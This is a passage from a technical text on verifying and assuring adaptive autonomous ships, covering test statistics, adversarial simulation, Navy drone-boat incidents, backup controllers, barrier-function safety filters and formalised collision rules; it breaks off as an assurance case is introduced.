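Engineers can safely test rare conditions in a simulator, but its results are least certain where they have no measurements. Suppose the example ship's trials, in waves up to 2.5 m, show that waves reduce the rudder's effect by up to 5 percent. That result fits both a loss of 2 percent per metre of wave height and a loss of 0.8 percent times the square of the height in metres. Below 2.5 m, the two formulas differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, which measurement noise can hide. In 6 m waves, the first gives a loss of 12 percent and the second 29 percent.

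Tests against an opponent are weaker evidence still, because one who has watched the ship evade ten scripted attacks will try something else.

Adaptation also makes testing harder because the ship's behaviour may depend on its history. For a ship with fixed software, there are 455 possible combinations of three of the 15 conditions listed earlier. If the ship adapts to each condition in turn, the order may matter too, which gives 2,730 sequences. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that a system that learns may stop behaving as its approval documents describe, and that a single approval before service may not be enough. Ordinary software updates raise the same problem. According to Vasanthan and colleagues, current rules require someone to consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests.

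### How many ship-years a test needs

Statistics give a minimum for how much testing a claim requires. If serious collisions happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per ship-year, the probability of seeing none in n ship-years is e^(−λn). If λ were above 3/n, this probability would be below about 5 percent, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. With no serious collisions in n ship-years, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

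| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free ship-years needed | Time with 100 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Under one serious collision per 100 ship-years | 300 | 3 years |
| Under one per 1,000 ship-years | 3,000 | 30 years |
| Under one per 1,000 ship-years of OOD operation, if 2% of operation is OOD | 150,000 | 1,500 years |

The last row requires 150,000 ship-years because only 2 percent of them, or 3,000, would be OOD. One collision during the 3,000 ship-years in the second row would raise the requirement to about 4,700. The US Navy's four prototypes ran for about 4,400 hours, or half a ship-year, in the exercise that ended in January 2024. Even without a serious collision, that would only show a rate below about six per ship-year.

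A record of 3,000 failure-free ship-years, 60 of them in OOD conditions, covers the OOD risk as long as the OOD share stays at 2 percent. Sixty ship-years without a failure limit the OOD rate to one collision per 20 ship-years of OOD operation, which adds at most one per 1,000 ship-years overall. If the ship moves to contested waters and is OOD half the time, the overall rate from OOD operation could be as high as one collision per 40 ship-years.

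The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, the software stays the same and someone notices every failure. Adaptation breaks at least one of these assumptions because it changes the ship's software or settings.

The classic treatment of the problem is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on aircraft and other life-critical systems, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would fail once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The example ship's target of one collision per 1,000 ship-years is about a thousand times less strict, but no fleet of autonomous ships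 that exists today could show by testing that it meets the target.

Butler and Finelli assume a constant probability of failure for each input. They add that if this probability varies during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. This applies to an adapting ship, because its probability of failure changes as it adapts.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. Developers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but for one experimental program this would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Or developers could run two separately written programs and rely on at least one being right. If each failed independently in one encounter in 1,000, both would fail together in one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence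 at such low failure rates. Two collision-avoidance programs may well fail in the same encounters, for instance because both receive the same wrong position.

Later sources describe similar limits. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

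### Prior evidence and targeted tests

These figures describe testing that starts from no knowledge and waits for trouble to arise. Engineers can do better on both counts.

Prior evidence can count as test time. In a Bayesian calculation, the tester expresses existing belief about the rate λ as a probability distribution, such as one proportional to e^(−bλ). After n failure-free ship-years, the distribution is proportional to e^(−(b+n)λ) and the 95 percent bound is about 3/(b + n), so the earlier evidence counts as b failure-free ship-years. If records from sister ships justify b = 2,000, the example ship needs only 1,000 more failure-free ship-years to reach the second row of the table.

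The value of b is disputed. If the sister ships sailed mostly in calm water with working GNSS, their records provide little evidence about jamming or ice, so b may be close to zero for OOD operation even if it is large for ordinary voyages. Physical knowledge may be a better source of evidence. The steering calculation shows that the damaged ship cannot hold course once the wind requires more than 35° of rudder, and confirming this does not require a thousand ship-years of operation.

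Targeted tests take much less time because they leave out the uneventful hours. Suppose the example ship has ten dangerous unfamiliar encounters a year. To stay under one collision per 1,000 ship-years, it must fail in fewer than one such encounter in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. At ten minutes each, they take 5,000 hours, or about seven months on one simulator running in real time. The result depends on the estimate of ten encounters a year and on the simulated encounters being a fair sample of the real ones. An unfamiliar kind of encounter that nobody simulated is missing from both the estimate and the sample.

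Faster simulation does not remove the need for sea trials. If 100 computers each simulate voyages at 1,000 times real time, they cover 3,000 ship-years in 11 days. The results would support a claim about the simulated ship in the simulated sea, but sea trials would still have to show how closely the simulation matches the real ship and sea.

### Generating encounters and scoring them

A practical test procedure starts with a set of encounters between ships. Sitorus and colleagues used DNV's Ship Traffic Generator to create theirs. The tester specifies the ship's position, course and speed, the other vessel's relative bearing and speed, and the time at which the two should meet. The software then calculates starting positions and routes that produce this encounter. Many researchers also use the Imazu problems, 22 standard encounters with a high risk of collision.

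Varying bearings, speeds and times produces far more encounters than anyone can examine. Bolbot (2021) describes a way to reduce the number by sampling many encounters, keeping those that meet fixed criteria for danger, and grouping similar ones so that a few can represent each group. This works if similar encounters lead to similar behaviour. A planner that acts only when another vessel will pass within 500 m may behave differently at 499 m and 501 m, so testers should add cases on both sides of every such threshold.

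Each simulation then needs a score. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and Pedersen, 2022) expresses requirements in a formal language that can describe conditions over time, so that software can calculate by how much a ship met or missed each one. For the requirement "always stay at least 500 m from other vessels", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 500 m. A ship whose closest approach is 606 m scores 106, and one whose closest approach is 480 m scores −20. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the score shows which passes were narrow, so the next simulations can concentrate on similar encounters.

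Numbers like these are not enough to judge whether a manoeuvre was good seamanship. Vasanthan and colleagues recommend that experienced testers also do spot checks and examine individual cases themselves. For the example ship, mariners might review 200 random runs and the 100 lowest-scoring ones. The random runs matter because bad behaviour can score highly.

### Searching for failures

A tester can train software to create encounters that a ship handles badly, rather than sampling encounters. One version of this is adaptive stress testing, which has also been used in the automotive and aircraft industries. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied it to a small passenger ferry.

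In a newer version, Sitorus and colleagues simulated two vessels and a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and trained a policy by trial and error to steer the two vessels into the ship's path. From 250 seconds into a run, the policy could give each vessel up to five new waypoints, with turns limited to 30 degrees. It lost points for missing the ship, and more for wider misses. It also lost points for abrupt changes of direction, so that the vessels would move plausibly. The ship's subsystems ran as sealed programs that exchanged only inputs and outputs, which would let several companies test their products together without revealing their code.

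After training for 10 million decision steps on 100 traffic cases, the policy produced a collision in 68 of them. Two policies trained with other algorithms, neither of which could remember earlier observations, produced collisions in 58 and 54. Some of the difference could be chance, but the first policy's memory probably helped, because the sealed programs hid part of what was happening.

The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple. It responded to a threat by halving the throttle and turning a fixed angle to starboard, and it could react to only one vessel at a time. The researchers knew of this weakness beforehand, so the study shows that the search can exploit a known flaw, which is easier than finding an unknown one in a mature system. The 68 percent figure does not estimate collision risk, because ordinary crews do not steer to intercept other vessels. It comes closer to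 describing an encounter with hostile boats, although their crews could also turn abruptly.

The 32 cases without a collision prove even less, because a stronger search might have found a collision in some of them. Sitorus and colleagues state that such a search gives no formal proof of correctness. For the example ship, testers should run the same cases with vessels that hold their course, to see how many collisions the search itself adds. They should then study what the failures have in common.

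Sitorus and colleagues report that a trained policy remains effective after testers replace the collision-avoidance system with another version. This would be useful for a ship that adapts, because its developers could save the ship's parameters after each simulated storm or fault and run the search against every saved version. They should also let the search choose the data the ship adapts to, since an opponent might do the same.

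### Varying the weather and the faults

The next step is to repeat the encounters in bad conditions. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* describes how researchers at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping did this in a simulated Port of Los Angeles. A 175-metre container ship under automatic control met a crossing vessel and a head-on vessel, all at 10 m/s. Rain and fog weakened the radar echoes, which made the measured positions and speeds less accurate.

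| Weather | Rain | Wave height | Closest distance to crossing vessel | Closest distance to head-on vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | 0.5 m | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | 50 mm/h | 1.0 m | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | 100 mm/h | 1.5 m | 610 m | 1,137 m |

In the worst weather, the ship was reacting to radar noise, although it was safest there if judged by distance alone. Radar errors grew from about 0.1 m and 0.02 m/s to about 60 m and 15 m/s, and the latter is more than the vessels' real speed. The ship's software triggered avoidance four times within ten seconds while the other vessels were still outside the danger zone, and the ship then swung up to 55 degrees off its heading, compared with 31.5 degrees in ideal weather. The researchers acknowledge that such unnecessary manoeuvres could be dangerous in heavy traffic. A test should therefore count false triggers and changes of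 course as well as measure distance.

In a second experiment in the same severe weather, a more powerful radar reduced the distance to the head-on vessel from 1,137 m to 771 m, close to the 701 m in ideal weather. Most of the detour was therefore due to poor radar data, and little of it to the waves, which were small even in the "severe" case.

The researchers conclude that the ship's basic algorithms are robust because it kept a safe distance throughout, but one encounter is too little evidence for that. Their radar model, as they describe it, also leaves out sea clutter, the radar echoes from waves. The model makes a vessel's measured position less accurate in bad weather, but it does not simulate a wooden boat disappearing among those echoes, which may be the greater danger.

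Dugan and Skjetne (2023) report in *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA* that testers typically derive fault tests from an analysis of how each component can fail and what would follow. Methods for testing whether the systems work together are less clear. Systems can fail together even when every component works, for example if a new radar sends distances in nautical miles to a planner that uses metres.

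For the example ship, the 15 conditions form 105 pairs, a few of which make no sense. Running every pair in each of the 22 Imazu encounters takes 2,310 simulations, or 16 days on one computer at ten minutes each. The timing of a fault also matters, since a radar that fails five minutes before the closest approach leaves the ship more options than one that fails 30 seconds before. Trying ten different times raises the total to 160 days on one computer, or 16 days on ten.

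### Withholding conditions from the developers

Developers who know the test conditions will tune the ship to them, even without meaning to, so some tests should use conditions the developers have not seen.

DARPA's LINC programme planned to test teams' software in conditions not disclosed to them beforehand. Its 2021 call for proposals scheduled seven exercises and three end-of-phase tests over 48 months. The organisers would tell the teams the dimensions of the course and the limits of its terrain before each exercise, but not before the end-of-phase tests. For those tests, the teams would travel to a site chosen by DARPA, install their software on a government vehicle and might face challenges that the exercises had not included.

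DARPA also planned to simulate damage and modifications during the exercises. The organisers could load the robot unevenly, switch off sensors, change how strongly its motors responded, or remotely drain a water tank on top of it while it drove. They would score the teams on the time taken and the number of upsets or failures.

Passing such a test shows that a team's software can cope with a course it was not tuned for, on a vehicle the team's engineers did not prepare. This is considerably better evidence than success in a company's own demonstration. But the same government group designed the exercises and the tests, and the call lists the kinds of hindrance to expect. A pass therefore shows that the software can handle new examples of roughly known problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the software can handle a kind of problem that neither its developers nor the organisers thought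 of. The first phase also used a tracked robot weighing about 10 kg, which can stop safely almost anywhere.

The number of runs also limits what a test can show. If a system passes all 30 independent withheld runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 10 percent, and this bound applies only to conditions chosen in the same way as those in the runs.

For the example ship, an independent tester should withhold from the developers whole kinds of change as well as new values of familiar ones. If the developers have tested a rudder at 80 and 60 percent of its normal effect, a test at 70 percent reveals little, and a test with a rudder that sticks for three seconds at a time reveals more. Each withheld condition is a fair test only once. After a failure, the developers will study the condition and correct the software, so passing a repeat test shows only that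 the correction works. The tester therefore needs unused conditions in reserve for every major update.

### What sea trials add and how they fail

Sea trials are too short to establish a low failure rate, but they can show whether the simulator is accurate. Before a trial, the developers should record the simulator's predictions for radar errors and for how the ship turns and stops. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 400 m and the ship takes 520 m, the developers have to correct the simulator and repeat the affected simulations, starting with those in which the ship stopped with less than 120 m to spare.

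Trials also expose problems that nobody put into the simulator, as several US Navy tests of small drone boats did in 2025. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal account, reports that when the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats in May, they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The boats relied on Anduril's Lattice autonomy software. Four sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report, while the Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely.

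On 23 June, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies was under tow when someone accidentally sent a command that started its engine. It accelerated, hit the support boat and capsized it, throwing the skipper into the water. He was unhurt (The Maritime Executive, *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025).

In the third incident, off California in July, a boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and, citing one unnamed person, attributes the June and July incidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation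 Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

These accidents seem to have come from the connections between products and people, which Dugan and Skjetne consider the hardest part to test methodically. Neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive blames weather, jamming or an opponent. A simulation with one autonomous ship among ordinary traffic would not have reproduced the July collision, because it would not include a second autonomous vessel stopping without warning.

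The May incident also matters for the statistics, because one fault can stop a large part of a fleet at once when many boats run the same software. A year of operating 100 ships with identical software therefore provides less evidence than 100 independent ship-years, especially about faults that appear only in a condition none of the ships has met.

Anduril defends failures of this kind. A spokesperson told Reuters that test failures are a "natural – and intentional" part of improving systems, and that the incidents were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. The spokesperson was responding to reports that mainly concerned the company's air drones. The first point is reasonable, since a trial that never fails is probably too easy. The second is less convincing without a full count of tests, conditions and failures, because outsiders cannot tell whether the drone boats fail in one trial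 in ten or one in a thousand.

The three incidents suggest specific tests for the example ship. Testers should check that it refuses engine commands while under tow unless an operator confirms them. They should also check that it detects and avoids a stationary, unlit boat that broadcasts no AIS, at different speeds and in different waves. Finally, they should stop several autonomous vessels at once in a busy channel to find out whether a fallback that is safe for one ship is still safe when all of them use it.

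## Bounding what an adapting ship may do

No practical test campaign can cover every behaviour that a ship might adopt at sea. Engineers can instead leave the adapting software unverified and verify a much simpler component that limits its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this where complete verification is not feasible. The learned controller then stays in control only while the stated assumptions and safety conditions hold. The simpler component may do little more than compare two distances, so engineers can prove that it keeps the ship safe whatever the adapting software commands. The proof holds only if its assumptions about the ship and the sea are correct.

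### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller, which may be learned, with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. A decision module gives control to the backup before the ship reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. *GURU* (2026) attributes the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says the design was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and update software on safety-critical systems. It therefore suits an adapting ship, whose controller may change as often as every hour.

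On the example ship, the fixed controller could be the backup. Suppose the adapting controller has pointed the ship 0.2 rad (11°) towards the edge of a channel at 6 m/s, and the backup applies 0.2 rad of opposite rudder. By the steering equation, with K = 0.05 per second, T = 10 seconds and no wind, the ship moves another 21 m sideways before it runs parallel to the edge. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup at least 21 m from the edge, or at least 35 m if damage halves K.

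The backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers underestimate this region, the ship switches to the backup more often than it needs to, and if they overestimate it, the ship may switch too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recalculates the region during operation and chooses among several backups. Its system for mobile robots stayed safe under injected faults. On a ship, such a method would depend on detecting that K had changed.

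The decision module can also return control to the adapting controller once the ship is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. The adapting controller should then restart from its pre-departure values. Switching controllers does not help if both rely on the same broken gyroscope. To avoid shared faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same software.

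### Correcting individual commands

A safety filter leaves the adapting controller in charge and changes only its unsafe commands. One kind uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the ship's state x is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt) and never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. A larger α lets the ship approach the limit faster before the filter acts.

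A predictive safety filter uses a ship model to simulate the next seconds or minutes and looks for the smallest change to the proposed command that leaves the ship a safe path. The path must end in a state from which the ship can remain safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the filter could approve a path that is safe for the 25 seconds it simulates but hits a rock in the 26th. Designers can combine predictive and barrier methods. In *Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods* (2025), a predictive planner chooses a route through a narrow canal using an approximation of the vessel's shape, and a barrier filter then corrects the commands to allow for the vessel's full size.

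### A filter that brakes 240 metres too late

Suppose the example ship approaches a stationary obstacle at 6 m/s. A ship with speed v and constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 360 m at 0.05 m/s². For an obstacle at distance d, a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after an emergency stop. If u is the commanded deceleration, then dh/dt = v(u/a − 1), and the barrier condition becomes

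u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

With α = 0.1 per second, the filter first intervenes 420 m from the obstacle. If the ship is still moving at 6 m/s at 390 m, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 0.025 m/s², and at 360 m it requires the full 0.05 m/s².

If weather or damage cuts the available deceleration to 0.03 m/s², the ship needs 600 m to stop. A filter still set for 0.05 m/s² starts full braking 360 m from the obstacle, which is 240 m too late, and the ship hits it at about 3.8 m/s. The filter's software has worked as designed, and its mathematics is correct for a ship that can brake at 0.05 m/s².

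The guarantee therefore needs a sound lower bound on deceleration, a value the ship can achieve in every condition the proof covers. With a bound of 0.03 m/s², the filter brakes earlier than necessary in good conditions, but this matters little in open water. A much lower bound would be impractical. At 0.005 m/s², the calculated stopping distance is 3,600 m, almost the ship's visibility limit, so the ship would brake for nearly everything it detected ahead.

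If the adapting component supplies the bound from its own estimate of how the ship responds, the filter can no longer protect against that component's errors, because it depends on that estimate. A faulty speed log, for example, could cause the component to report 0.05 when the true value is 0.03, and the filter would again brake 240 m too late.

A safer rule lets adaptation make the filter more cautious but never less. The filter can use the smaller of the fixed deceleration bound, 0.03 m/s², and the adapted estimate. An estimate of 0.05 m/s² changes nothing, while an estimate of 0.02 m/s² extends the stopping distance to 900 m. If the true value falls to 0.02 m/s² but the estimate stays at 0.03 m/s² or above, the filter still starts slowing the ship 300 m too late. Before entering a channel, the ship could check the bound by slowing from 6 to 5 m/s, which should take no more than 183 m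 if it can decelerate at 0.03 m/s² or more. This tests the ship's deceleration in the current weather, though only over part of the speed range.

### Limiting the adapted values

Engineers can also set limits on the values that the software adapts. For the fixed controller, stability requires k_p·(1 + K·k_d) > T·k_i. Suppose the software may adjust k_p between 0.5 and 2 and k_i between 0.01 and 0.04 per second, while K stays positive and k_d is never negative. The worst combination has the smallest k_p and the largest k_i. With T = 10 seconds, the left side is then at least 0.5 and the right side is 0.4, so every permitted combination meets the condition. This check would fail if T rose above 12.5 seconds, for instance because the ship was carrying more cargo than expected.

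This proof treats the gains as constant. A system can become unstable if it changes quickly between settings that are each stable on their own, so the design must also limit how fast the gains change. At 1 percent a minute, halving a gain takes 69 minutes. That is fast enough to adapt to fuel consumption or gradual icing but too slow for sudden damage, which the backup controller has to handle. Adaptation should also stop whenever sensor readings conflict or the rudder moves too little to provide useful data.

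### What maritime filters have achieved

Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, tested a predictive filter on a simulated 1:70 replica of a supply ship. A network trained by trial and error proposed the commands, and the filter predicted 25 seconds ahead. In 100 runs on each of three kinds of randomly generated course, the ship collided in 2, 4 and 5 percent of runs with the network alone and in none with the filter.

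The next tests simulated the vessel on maps of three areas around the Trondheim fjord, with recorded ship traffic. In the first area, the vessel collided in 17 percent of runs with the network alone and in none with the filter added. Across all three areas, it collided in 3 of 300 runs with the filter. In one of these collisions, the filter had predicted that another ship would sail straight on, but that ship turned towards the vessel. The recorded ships did not react to the simulated vessel, so the traffic was less cooperative than usual.

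Two features of the filter weaken its guarantee. Vaaler and colleagues let it exceed its distance limits, at a penalty, so that the calculation always had a solution. They also proved the final state safe only for a simplified linear model of the ship, and they advise further checks on the full model. The filter received continually updated estimates of wind and current forces, which is a form of adaptation. However, they kept the estimator's gains small for stability and capped the simulated forces at about 20 percent of the maximum thrust, or about 10 percent for turning. These forces were far weaker, relative to the vessel's control force, than the strong wind in the steering example.

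The same study suggests that a controller can come to depend on a filter that protects it while it learns. A network trained behind the filter without any penalty for danger avoided collisions in only 23 percent of runs once the filter was switched off, compared with 94 percent for a network penalized for each correction. The example ship should therefore count its filter's corrections and stop adapting if they become more frequent.

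Syntakas and Vlachos (2025), in *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a 425-tonne platform in wind, waves and current modelled on Mediterranean measurements. Thrust changes a vessel's acceleration before its position, so they use a second-order condition:

d²h/dt² + 2α·dh/dt + α²h ≥ 0.

The proof assumes that the disturbing forces have a known limit and that a safe command exists at every moment. The platform's three thrusters produce up to 20 kN each, enough to accelerate it at about 0.14 m/s². If a storm pushed with 40 kN, countering it would leave only a third of the total thrust, and there might be no safe command.

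The proof also has two gaps. First, the inequality that the filter enforces depends only on the platform's current state and does not account for the disturbance, so a gust could break the real condition while the calculated one still held. Second, the theorem requires only that the platform starts outside the obstacle. The platform must also start slowly enough that dh/dt + αh is at least zero, because no filter can stop a vessel in time if it starts one metre away and is moving toward a rock at full speed.

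A ship needs more room to stop when another vessel is approaching. The example ship takes 200 seconds to stop when decelerating at 0.03 m/s². In that time an oncoming vessel at 6 m/s covers 1,200 m, so the two need 1,800 m between them instead of 600 m. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed for the case where the other vessel takes the most dangerous action it can. The barrier function is h = d² − r², where d is the distance between the vessels and r is a safety radius.

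With r = 500 m and α = 0.02 per second (invented values), this condition limits the closing speed to 7.5 m/s at a distance of 1,000 m. If the other vessel can do 6 m/s, the example ship may approach at no more than 1.5 m/s. At 500 m, it has to move away at 6 m/s, its full cruising speed. The method works only if the ship can move at least as fast as its neighbour. Against a speedboat doing 15 m/s, the ship would eventually have no safe command. The method also needs the neighbour's position and maximum speed, and it doesn't account for the delay before a vessel reaches a new speed or turn rate. That delay matters more for a 60-metre ship than for a small boat.

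Paine and colleagues tested the filter on three uncrewed vessels alongside one steered by a person, and report that it coped with uncooperative human behaviour. They found that it was safest and most efficient when combined with software that follows the COLREGs. A plausible reason is that a filter that only keeps vessels apart may turn one the wrong way and confuse another crew.

### Turning the COLREGs into formulas

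A filter can enforce traffic rules if someone expresses them precisely enough. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, do this in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some point in this period") to ordinary logic. With the times from their experiments, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is roughly

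G(crossing persists → F[0, 130 s](turn to starboard) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s](no collision course)).

If the crossing situation lasts through a 60-second reaction time, the ship must make its turn within 130 seconds, and the two vessels must be off a collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds. The turn must be at least 20 degrees so that the other vessel's crew can notice it. Torben and colleagues used similar formulas to score finished simulations. Krasowski and Althoff apply theirs before each decision. They search for manoeuvres that satisfy the rules and let a learned policy choose only from those.

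A separate check assumes that the other vessel could move in any way at up to 10 m/s, with acceleration of up to 0.045 m/s². If that vessel could reach the ship's path within three minutes, a fixed emergency controller takes over.

They trained policies to steer a simulated 175-metre container ship through 1,400 invented encounters, then tested them on 600 more invented encounters and 49 critical ones taken from AIS records off the US coast in January 2019. Each result is the average of ten training runs.

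| Policy | Reached goal, invented | Collided, invented | Reached goal, recorded | Collided, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following rules, no check | 90.7% | 2.85% | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Same policy, check added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Trained with the check | 86.3% | 0% | 78.2% | 0% |

The checked policies never broke the formalised rules, whereas the unchecked one broke them about twice per invented encounter. The proof covers compliance with the rules, but the absence of collisions is only a test result. Having no collisions in 600 independent encounters supports a collision rate below about 0.5 percent. Krasowski and Althoff could not verify the emergency manoeuvre because the COLREGs do not define what minimises risk. They also assume open sea, two vessels and no measurement errors. With three vessels, the rules can require a ship to hold its course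 for one vessel and turn for the other.

Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the fall from 90.7 to 47.6 percent occurred because the filter forced the controller into situations it had rarely met in training. Adding a filter to a finished learned controller can therefore push it out of distribution even in ordinary weather. The ship stayed safe in these tests but often failed to reach its destination. Developers should train and test the controller with its filter switched on.

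*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adapts the same formulas to search for encounters in which a policy breaks the rules. This can improve the policy, but any such search may miss violations.

### Checking an adapted controller at sea

A filter judges the next command, whereas a probabilistic model can estimate the risk over a longer stretch of the voyage. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, use such a model to adapt a ship outside its ODD. Their method, SAVE, comes mainly from the University of York and works as follows:

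1. Before departure, engineers divide the ODD into situations. In one example, each situation combines the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high) with the time to collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations.
2. Tests supply the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a known type of failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current situation.
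3. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of failure from each starting situation. The situation's criticality score is the amount by which this probability exceeds a stated limit.
4. At sea, the ship updates the probabilities from what it observes and repeats the calculation.
5. If the current situation breaks a limit, the software blocks the situation with the worst score and recalculates, until the model meets every limit or the software has blocked as many situations as it may.

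Blocking a situation means modelling it as one where the ship stops and nothing further happens. Suppose a ship in light traffic has a 10 percent chance of entering dense traffic at each step. In dense traffic, it has a 20 percent chance of failure and otherwise returns to light traffic. The probability of failure within 50 steps is about 60 percent. If the software blocks dense traffic, the calculated probability drops to zero, because in the model a ship that enters dense traffic now stops safely.

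The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the case study, blocking means a crash stop, which takes the example ship 360 or 600 m, depending on its deceleration. The model would also have to include the hazards of stopping.

The case study used a simplified ship among two types of crewed vessel and represented conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD) by randomly disturbing the transition probabilities. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in all 20 variants. SAVE found a controller that met the limits in 14 of them, blocking no more than four situations each time.

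These limits were very loose. The probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 99 percent over the next 50 situations, and the probability of a near-collision below 95 percent. A controller with a 94 percent chance of a near-collision would meet the second limit. The experiment shows that the calculation can find a controller that meets a stated limit, but not that it can find one safe enough for a ship.

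The guarantee applies to the Markov chain, so engineers must show that the chain represents what happens at sea, which is slow when events are rare. By the rule of three used for ship-years, a ship must encounter a situation about 300 times without a failure before engineers can put the probability of failure there below 1 percent. They must also list the types of failure before departure, and SAVE would not account for a severed towline unless it was listed. More detailed lists quickly become unwieldy. If each of the example ship's 15 conditions can be present or absent, there are 32,768 situations and over a billion possible transitions.

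### Whether the proofs only move the problem

One objection to all these methods is that they do not remove the OOD problem. The adapting controller no longer has to be right in a storm, but the deceleration bound, the sensor data and the ship model still do. If the unfamiliar condition makes any of these wrong, the proof gives no protection and may give false confidence.

Defenders can reply that the remaining assumptions are fewer and easier to check. A network with 10,000 adjustable values has no meaningful list of safe settings, whereas the stopping filter relies on a handful of physical claims:

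| Assumption | How engineers can check it | What may escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| The ship can decelerate at 0.03 m/s² | Stopping trials; a short slowdown at sea | Worse weather than in the trials; sudden damage |
| Measured distances are within 50 m | Trials with targets at known positions | An error that all sensors share |
| Other vessels stay below a stated speed | Traffic records | A fast boat with hostile intent |
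| Every obstacle appears in the filter's input | Detection trials | A wooden boat in sea clutter; a towline |
| A safe command always exists | Calculation with the ship model | Several hazards at once; forces missing from the model |

The reply is persuasive for deceleration. If all of 59 stopping trials reach 0.03 m/s², engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of stops in similar conditions will do so. No comparable test could cover everything a learning controller might do. But the result does not extend to a storm worse than any in the trials, so the OOD problem remains on a smaller scale. A 95 percent success rate is also too low for a proof that requires every stop to reach 0.03 m/s², so engineers should set the bound well below the lowest deceleration measured.

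The filter can also allow for measurement errors if they have a limit. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes how to tighten a safety condition by the largest effect such an error could have. For example, if a distance is known to within 50 m, the filter acts 50 m earlier.

The objection holds for perception, because no margin allows for a boat or towline that is missing from the filter's input. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the backup idea to perception, and the example ship's filter could likewise require it to avoid every strong radar echo, however the learned model classifies it. This would protect against misclassified hulls but not against the towline, which may give no usable echo.

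The ship therefore has to monitor the filter's assumptions as well as its commands. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates written for the UK's defence laboratory, divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The example ship's environmental guard could compare the waves with those in the stopping trials. If the waves are higher and the ship may decelerate at only 0.015 m/s², it would have to slow to about 4.2 m/s to stop within 600 m. But in the strong wind of the steering example, it cannot hold course below about 4.9 m/s. It needs 800 m to stop from that speed, so it has to keep at least 800 m of clear water ahead or stay out of the channel.

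## Building the assurance case and seeking approval

Engineers who have trial results, a safety filter and a fallback plan must still persuade someone else that the ship should be allowed to sail. They usually do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case starts with one claim and splits it into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. It also states its assumptions so that critics can challenge each one.

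### One claim for the example ship

The example ship's models cover waves up to 2.5 m. Suppose its owner wants permission to keep sailing in higher ones and makes this claim (all numbers are again invented):

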